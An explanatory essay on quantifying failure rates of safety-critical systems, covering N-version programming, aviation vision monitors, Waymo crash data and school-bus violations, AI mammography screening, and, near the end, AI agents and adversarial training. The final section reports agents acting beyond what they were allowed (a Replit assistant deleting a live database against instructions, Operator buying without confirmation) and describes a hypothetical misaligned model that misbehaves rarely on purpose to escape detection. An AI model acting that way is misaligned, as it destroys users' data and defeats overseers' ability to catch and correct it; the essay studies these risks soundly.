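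Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that physical hardware failures are independent if the channels have separate housings and power supplies and are well shielded from each other and their surroundings. But these measures don't prevent two programmers from making the same mistake. When programs tend to fail on the same inputs, as three do in Butler and Finelli's example, the system can fail hundreds of times as often as it would if their failures were independent.

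### Programs written separately

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions at once and uses the answer that most of them give. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently.

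Researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the answers against a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

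Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

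Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the experiment shared several faults with other programs. The programmers were students, and Shape of Code notes that later studies found much lower error rates, but lower error rates don't make the remaining errors independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 AI models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle.

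Writing programs in different languages often did not prevent them from failing together. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and in 81 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three with a majority vote failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes but keeps the shared ones. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about three, but would have reduced them by a factor of more than a thousand if the failures had been independent. These results come from one small programming problem, so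 the factor of three may not apply to others.

### From a hazard to a miss rate per image

If a system has several safeguards, its designers have to work out how good each one must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the pilots before they enter a prohibited area.

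Pilots already look out for the signs, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A *fault tree*, a diagram of how part failures combine to cause a hazard, gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, so the system may miss at most one sign in 5,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴).

The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them produce a detection. It therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more images. If p is the chance of a miss on each image, and the misses are independent, then

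chance of missing the sign = Σ (12 choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where "12 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. The result reaches one in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at a false-negative rate of at most 0.1 per image. At that rate the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000. A network that is wrong on every tenth image can thus be good enough, and testers can check its miss rate with about 26,000 independent images.

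The weak point is the assumption of independence. By the same formula, a network that missed 2% of images would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. That figure is not credible, because mud on a sign appears in all 12 images. Suppose 1% of signs have a problem like this and the network misses them in every image, while it misses 9% of the images of all other signs. Its overall miss rate is just under 10% per image, which meets the requirement. But it misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

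Pai accepts that the images aren't independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that testers must check them on realistic sequences of images. That is reasonable as long as they also check the limit for whole signs, which he lists as a separate requirement. That check takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, by the rule of three. The number is practical only because the pilots are also looking, which allows such a mild limit.

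### Monitors and fallbacks

A second safeguard can do a different job from the first. A *monitor* checks a complicated component for signs of error and switches to a simpler *fallback* when it finds one. The fallback may perform worse in ordinary use, but it can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct.

Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. The monitor overlooks one such error in 1,000, and the fallback fails once in every 10,000 times the system needs it. Then

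rate of accidents ≈ 10⁻³ × (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from errors that the monitor overlooks, so a better fallback would hardly help.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates such an arrangement for vehicles that follow a human driver in a close line. A neural network reads the speed limit from road signs. The monitor compares each image with the training images, and if it differs too much from them, the vehicle stops relying on the network and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

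This kind of protection needs a safe state to fall back to. Knight and Leveson describe railways around Gothenburg where two separately written programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A stopped train is normally safe, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. In their other example, the Airbus A310 also used two programs, to control the flaps and slats that give a slow aircraft more lift. If the programs disagreed, the system disconnected itself, and the pilots used backup procedures to keep flying and land.

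An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it has to keep enough working equipment to reach a runway. Two channels are enough for a system that can shut down, because a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong. It doesn't show which channel is right, so a function that has to continue needs a third channel to outvote the faulty one, or a different way to do the job. Even for trains, the safe state depends on circumstances, since a burning train shouldn't stop in a tunnel.

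The monitor also has to detect the error. If both Gothenburg programs had wrongly shown a green signal, their outputs would have matched and the mistake would have gone undetected. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness. As the National Academies explain, a neural network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in some other feature, the network will treat it as familiar. A detector that checks whether the system is in the conditions it was designed for, such as clear weather, may also rely on a learned component that makes its own errors.

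Finally, the design has to leave enough time to act. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second, and the network has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to examine its 12 images. At twice the speed, the aircraft would pass the sign before the pilot had reacted.

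A system can sometimes gain time by being cautious. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down as it approaches, because it may be able to identify the object from closer up.

*Abstention*, when a system declines to answer, suits an app that identifies edible mushrooms, because a forager who gets no answer can leave the mushroom where it is. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait in the same way, so a diagnostic program that abstains helps only if someone else can make the diagnosis in time. Abstention also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, such as when the app classifies a death cap as edible with high confidence.

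### False alarms, lost service and tired people

Two signalling programs that each make a mistake once in 100,000 hours will disagree about once in 50,000 hours. The railway therefore has twice as many failures as it would with one program. Nearly all of them now stop trains instead of sending them the wrong way, so passengers are safer but are delayed more often.

A monitor for rare errors can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a component makes a dangerous error on one input in 100,000, and its monitor catches 99% of these errors but raises an alarm on 1% of the inputs the component handles correctly. In a million inputs, the monitor catches about ten errors and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If each alarm stops a factory line, the owner will soon want to make the monitor less sensitive, which would make it miss more errors.

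The monitor in the road-sign simulation has this problem by design. It runs a statistical test on each of an image's three colour channels and rejects the image if any result would occur by chance at most 1% of the time. If the tests work as intended, the monitor will reject between 1% and 3% of ordinary images. That is acceptable if the fallback only makes the vehicle drive a little less efficiently, but not if it makes the vehicle stop.

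Designers can reduce the number of alarms by improving the component. The National Academies describe its accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting more data and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. They also conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training gives little weight to rare events. A redundant learned monitor trained on similar data will probably be weak in the same rare situations, which makes β large where independence matters most.

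Handing control to a person avoids some of these problems, because people can often make sense of a situation that no designer expected. But the National Academies warn that human controllers may lose track of what is going on, miss signs of danger and take the wrong action. An operator who has watched a machine work perfectly for months is unlikely to be ready when it fails, and one who has dealt with a thousand false alarms may dismiss the next alarm.

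The runway system reverses these roles, so the person does the job and the machine monitors for lapses. This seems a better use of both, since the machine doesn't get bored. Suppose a pilot overlooks one sign in 1,000 and the system misses one in 5,000. If these lapses are independent, both will miss one sign in five million. But a pilot who has learned to rely on the alert may stop looking so carefully. If she overlooks half of the signs for which no alert sounds, both will miss one sign in 10,000. That is a tenth of the pilot's error rate when she worked alone, but 500 times the rate the designers would calculate if they assumed that the alert didn't change her behavior.

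## Driving and cancer screening: fatal errors judged by rates

A driver who looks away or a radiologist who overlooks a tumour can cause a death, but nobody holds either to a limit like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour. When a machine takes over part of their work, researchers mostly ask whether it makes fewer serious mistakes than people do, and so far the comparison favours the machine in both fields. But in 2025, driverless cars with an excellent average record kept driving past stopped school buses, and the average was little help in deciding how to respond.

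### Counting deaths by the mile

American roads have about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would take at least 6,000 years to reach one death at that rate. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. It used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the answer is

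3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. No company was close to that distance in 2016. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over those miles. Zero deaths would show only that a fleet's rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human figure, and a single death would raise that limit to about 1.7. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparisons cover only city streets.

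Early claims about deaths had far less evidence behind them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates that 7.14 million miles without a death would put the upper limit at 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 42 deaths per 100 million miles, so a record of that length couldn't exclude a death rate 30 times that of human drivers.

### What the injury figures show

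Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance can noticeably affect such a small count, and a fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over that distance could plausibly have had three. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is therefore probably between 85% and 99%.

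The reduction is uneven across types of crash. The counts below are for crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
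| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars from several companies with human-driven ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times something hit it from behind. For human-driven cars, the two happen equally often.

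Waymo's expected figures come from police records for the counties where it operates, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the "any injury" comparison, Waymo also raises the human count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate. Without the correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

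An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), found a smaller but still large difference. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be roughly 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports results by city ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

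Driverless crashes injure fewer people partly because about half of them happen with no passenger on board. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in his sample injured somebody, against 66% of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that the reduction is large, though its exact size remains uncertain.

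The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people in the newest cars, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

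### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district then reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six more.

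The cause was that Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses, according to the recall document quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. That rule makes sense in most traffic, but a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction to the bus and drive on.

Waymo installed a fix by November 17 and filed a recall for more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that he believed the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. By December 1, Austin had counted a 20th case. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at times when children get on and off buses, but a spokesman told CBS News that the company refused.

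In January 2026, a Waymo passed another school bus in Austin, this time after a human error. According to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

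Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix everywhere. NHTSA closed its original investigation the same week, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and data on how many stopped school buses its cars encountered isn't public.

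### Why a better average did not settle the matter

When CBS News asked about the buses, Waymo cited its overall record, which it described as a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That record is a strong argument for allowing driverless cars in a city, but it is almost no evidence about how they behave around school buses. If the fault had led to one badly injured child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from about three to four, and its reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

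The space around a stopped school bus is a critical region in the sense used for the mushroom app. Very little driving happens there, but a child may step into the road without looking. Most violations hurt nobody, so they don't appear in crash statistics. Checking whether Waymo does better there than human drivers would require counting violations per stopped bus for both. Twenty violations would be a rate of 1% if Waymo's cars met 2,000 stopped buses in Austin that autumn, but 10% if they met 200.

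Officials also had options besides accepting Waymo's cars with the fault or relying on human drivers. Waymo could repair the software, or stop operating near schools for about eight hours a day, and keep nearly all the benefit. Lives saved at intersections don't justify leaving a fault in place if it can be removed with little loss, even if the cars were already better than the average driver around buses.

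NHTSA likewise looks for particular defects. A spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the agency investigates possible safety defects and violations of its standards. A carmaker can't avoid a recall for faulty brakes in one model by showing that its other models have excellent brakes.

### The MASAI trial

In breast cancer screening, researchers can compare people and machines by experiment. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether software could safely replace some of that reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with high scores and one read the rest, all with help from the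 software's findings.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after screening found nothing, either between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the results. The detection figures below are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

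| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity (share of healthy women given a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

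The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result passed narrowly. It doesn't prove that AI support reduces interval cancers. In a programme that screens a million women, the result is compatible with anything from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more. The 20% margin is itself a permitted error rate, because up to 350 extra interval cancers per million women would have been acceptable in return for the benefits.

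AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but they present these figures only as descriptive. No one yet knows how many deaths AI support prevents.

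### Why screening programmes accept missed cancers

Radiologists could miss fewer cancers if they called back more women for further tests. At a specificity of 98.5%, about 15 women in 1,000 already get a false alarm, more than twice the number with a cancer that screening finds. At a specificity of 90%, about 100 would. False alarms cause anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out. Every programme therefore has to decide how many missed cancers to accept in order to limit false alarms.

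Even a perfect reader would miss some cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists found no sign of cancer even in hindsight. They judged the other 37 to be possible misses.

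Double reading by people also misses many cancers. German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, yet screening has lowered deaths from breast cancer in many countries. Delaying a programme until it could find every cancer would leave the cancers it can already find undetected in the meantime.

### What the two fields have in common

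A crash or a missed tumour can kill one person or a few, but it doesn't threaten the public as a whole, and other journeys and mammograms go ahead as before. The harm from a single error is therefore limited, which is one of the conditions for judging a system by its average performance.

That condition isn't sufficient, because a bad can of beans also kills only a few people, yet canners aim to produce practically none. They can remove almost all the danger with a few minutes of heat, but nobody knows how to do that for driving or mammography. If we reject a machine because it makes some fatal mistakes, people will go on driving and radiologists will go on reading X-rays, and we will be accepting their fatal mistakes instead.

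The comparison also requires counting the outcomes. Crashes leave police reports, and most missed cancers show up as diagnoses within a few years, but the data are incomplete. Waymo is the only driverless car company that publishes its mileage, so IIHS could count the police-reportable crashes of Cruise and Zoox but couldn't calculate a rate. IIHS also concluded that the present federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

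Counting errors also takes time, and the software can change in the meantime. The MASAI researchers enrolled their last participants in 2022 and published the interval cancer rate in 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of its software, and radiologists now have newer versions. Waymo combines the miles from all its past software releases, which makes the totals large enough to analyse but could hide a recent change for the worse.

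### One mistake in every car

A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers the children on her own route, but Waymo's software had the same error in more than 3,000 vehicles across several cities. Whether this affects the total harm depends on the size of the fleet and how quickly someone notices the error.

In late 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. If a bad update had made them ten times as dangerous as human drivers for one week, they would have had about four serious crashes, more than in their whole history up to June 2026. That would be terrible, but a city could recover from it. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at the rates above means roughly 700 to 850 deaths a week. If the same software drove every car in America, the bad update would raise that to at least 7,000 deaths in one week. So a good average at the present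 fleet size doesn't guarantee that the harm from a single fault will stay limited as the fleet grows. A company can reduce this danger by installing each update on a few cars first and keeping an older version ready.

Screening software has a slower form of the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* uses Norwegian mammograms to compare two versions of the program used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so there was no improvement. If a whole country used this program as MASAI did, mammograms from the other 55% of interval cancers would normally get only one reader in every clinic. If the program scores a woman's kind of tumour too low, it could also give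 her the same low score two years later, whereas two new radiologists might have disagreed with the first pair. The remaining radiologist is a safeguard, as long as she doesn't learn to trust the score too much.

### Errors that move to other people

A change that lowers the total number of errors can still leave some people worse off. Imagine two radiologists would miss 100 cancers and AI-supported reading would miss 88, but 30 of those 88 are cancers they would have found. Switching to AI-supported reading would help 42 women and harm 30. The trial compared two separate groups of women, so it can't show how many women the change would help and how many it would harm.

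Nobody can tell beforehand who the 30 will be, which makes the change easier to defend. If every woman's chance of a missed cancer falls, each has a reason to prefer the new method, including those whose cancers it later misses. This defence fails if the new errors are concentrated in a group identifiable in advance, such as women with dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see. Gommers and colleagues checked this and found a similar gain in sensitivity across ages and breast densities. The gain did not extend to in-situ cancers, which haven't yet spread into surrounding tissue.

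Waymo's table also shows fewer injuries in every type of crash listed, so the cars aren't making passengers safer by endangering pedestrians and cyclists. But Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched conditions, but over five times as many at dawn and dusk. Their sample included cars with only driver assistance, so the result may not hold for driverless ones. It is still a reason to publish crash rates by time of day. Waymo says it can't yet do this because nobody has suitable mileage data for human drivers. Children who ride school buses are also an identifiable group, and their parents have a fair complaint if the cars put them at greater risk, even when everyone else is safer.

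### Mistakes that no human would make

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point, since being killed by a drunk driver is no less bad for the victim than being killed by a less familiar kind of mistake.

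Still, people can have good reasons to worry more about a strange mistake. An impatient driver who passes a school bus presumably knows why it has stopped, and will brake hard if a child appears. A self-driving car that passes because it might be in the bus's way has failed to connect the bus with children, and may fail to make that connection elsewhere. According to Waymo's recall document, the system for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working throughout, which partly addresses this worry. Odd mistakes should become less alarming as the miles add up, but only in situations that occur many times in those miles.

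Blame also works differently for a company than for a driver. A driver who passes a school bus may lose her licence. Austin gave Waymo several fines of $300 each, probably too little to influence a company that size, so the deterrent has to come from regulators who can order a recall. These are reasons to require stronger evidence and closer supervision of driverless cars. They don't seem strong enough to justify keeping the cars off the road if that would mean 58 serious crashes instead of three.

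### Better than average, or as safe as a careful driver

A law can require driverless cars to cause less harm than the average driver, or to be as safe as a careful and competent one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both standards. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make the roads safer overall. In the United States, NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards.

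The gap between the two can be large because bad drivers raise the average. Suppose drunk or distracted people drive 5% of all miles and cause 40% of crashes. Everyone else then crashes at 63% of the average rate. If driverless cars that crashed 20% less often than average replaced all drivers, there would be fewer crashes overall, but a careful driver who switched would be about 27% more likely to crash than before.

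Waymo argues for deploying cars before they are perfect, citing a RAND model in which introducing cars slightly better than human drivers early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is persuasive if the cars replace average drivers and improve with use, but weaker if they mostly replace careful drivers, such as professional taxi drivers. Waymo's own injury figures are probably good enough in either case, since careful drivers would have to crash at less than a fifth of the average rate to match them.

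An average driver's crash rate is much easier to measure than a careful driver's. In its research, Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can only compare how the model and the software handle the same situations. The careful-driver standard therefore depends more on who chooses the situations, but it can also be used to judge a single one. A careful driver stops for a school bus and stays stopped, so a car that drives on falls short however good its average is, even if other vehicles also pass the bus, as five did in Austin.

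The careful-driver standard can also excuse harm that an average would count. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour near a school in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran into the road from between two vehicles in a queue. It braked before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. Crash statistics would include her as an injured pedestrian regardless of how the car was driven, but under the careful-driver standard, investigators would have to decide whether a careful driver could have stopped in time or would have been going more slowly past a queue outside a school.

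## General-purpose AI models

A self-driving car and a program that reads mammograms each do one job, so researchers can compare them with the people who did it before. But a general-purpose AI model, such as a language model, may draft a wedding speech for one customer and adjust the pumps at a waterworks for another. Its average error rate could be acceptable for the speech but far too high for the pumps.

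### One error rate in several jobs

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000. A company uses it to draft letters to customers, and a clerk who reads every draft catches nine out of ten mistakes. One letter in 10,000 then goes out with a serious mistake, and the company apologises. If a waterworks lets the same model set the chlorine dose a hundred times a day with nobody checking, it should expect a serious mistake every ten days.

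An *AI agent* is a model that carries out tasks itself, using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They think programmers have been able to adopt AI coding assistants widely, despite the mistakes, because a person normally approves the code before it takes effect.

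Similar mistakes do more harm when nobody has to approve an agent's action first. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. If either agent had only suggested the action, the user could have refused. These cases show that agents do take unauthorised actions outside the laboratory. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble.

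Helping someone with a weapon is a different kind of failure because the dangerous output is a correct answer. A model that gets the chemistry wrong is much less useful to a poisoner, so this failure can become more harmful as the model becomes more accurate. The person asking also chooses the question and can keep trying until the model gives the answer they want.

### A billion uses a day

Suppose people use a model a billion times a day, and one output in a billion is catastrophic. The developer should expect about one catastrophic output a day, or 365 a year. To keep the chance of any catastrophic output in a year below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 36 trillion. By the rule of three, testers would need about 110 trillion outputs without a failure to support that figure, which is 300 years of the model's normal use.

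Most such outputs might cause no harm, because the person who receives a dangerous answer doesn't want to use it or an operator stops a dangerous command in time. If only one in 10,000 led to a disaster, there would be a disaster about every 27 years. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the risk without improving the model, by limiting what its outputs can affect. But nobody has a good estimate of the fraction that would lead to disaster, and it would be much higher among people who sought the dangerous answer.

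At this scale, a failure that 100,000 tests would almost certainly miss could still happen a hundred times a day. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, worries about a system that fails this rarely on purpose. It would have a different aim from its developers but behave well in training. It would misbehave at random, so rarely that the developers would probably never see it happen before release.

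### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, five years before he defined the contrasting low-stakes setting, Paul Christiano described how developers might train a system to avoid catastrophes, which he defined as events so bad that people are unwilling to let them happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary training can't reliably prevent such events without strong statistical assumptions, because the system has to make a mistake before it can learn from it.

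In Christiano's "learning with catastrophes" model, a system goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript of what the system observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. The developers have an *oracle*, a judge who can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the judge could be a person in quality control. A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people had a right to expect the system to handle them.

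The developers can show the oracle invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the system has acted in the world. Once the system is in use, there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure. Christiano therefore measures performance with two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if none occurs.

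Combining reward and the chance of catastrophe into one score could hide a large difference in risk. Suppose one system earns a reward of 0.95 per episode with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and another earns 0.90 with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If a catastrophe counted only as an episode with no reward, the first system would average 0.949 and look better, although it would probably cause a catastrophe within a thousand episodes.

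With unlimited use of the oracle, developers could remove the catastrophic behaviour in advance. Before each episode, they would run the system in every possible situation. If any transcript was catastrophic, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends if the system is a competent learner. But the search would take far too long for any real system. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ different 50-word messages.

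He suggested replacing the full search with an adversary, a second system that learns to produce situations where the first one fails. If the adversary can't cause a catastrophe in a set number of attempts, the developers go on to a real episode. This is a form of *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that a model handles badly and training it on them.

Christiano didn't expect this to be enough on its own, because the adversary will miss some failures however long it searches. In 2018 he gave the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The tenth would take 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. The outside world is far more complex than any training process, so it could produce the thirtieth much sooner.

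The model also assumes that some policy, or way of choosing actions, never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. One reader objected that such a policy may not exist. If the oracle judges only by outcomes and the surroundings can do anything, some surroundings will produce a disaster however the system acts. For example, an earthquake can burst a water main even under the best possible controller.

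The reader thought the problem could be solved by limiting what the surroundings can do or by having the oracle judge the system's actions too. Christiano's definition seems to take the second approach, since it requires a bad decision. This makes the assumption more plausible, but a system with no catastrophic transcripts could still be involved in disasters. For example, a controller that reasonably relied on a faulty chlorine sensor could poison the town without making a bad decision.

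The oracle could fail if a powerful system did something catastrophic that looked harmless to a human judge. Christiano proposed using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges. That could work, but only if people already have some very capable AI systems they can trust.

### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the research organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The catastrophe was a fourth sentence in which somebody was injured or an existing injury got worse. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability of an injury in each proposed sentence, and the system kept drawing new sentences until the classifier accepted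 one.

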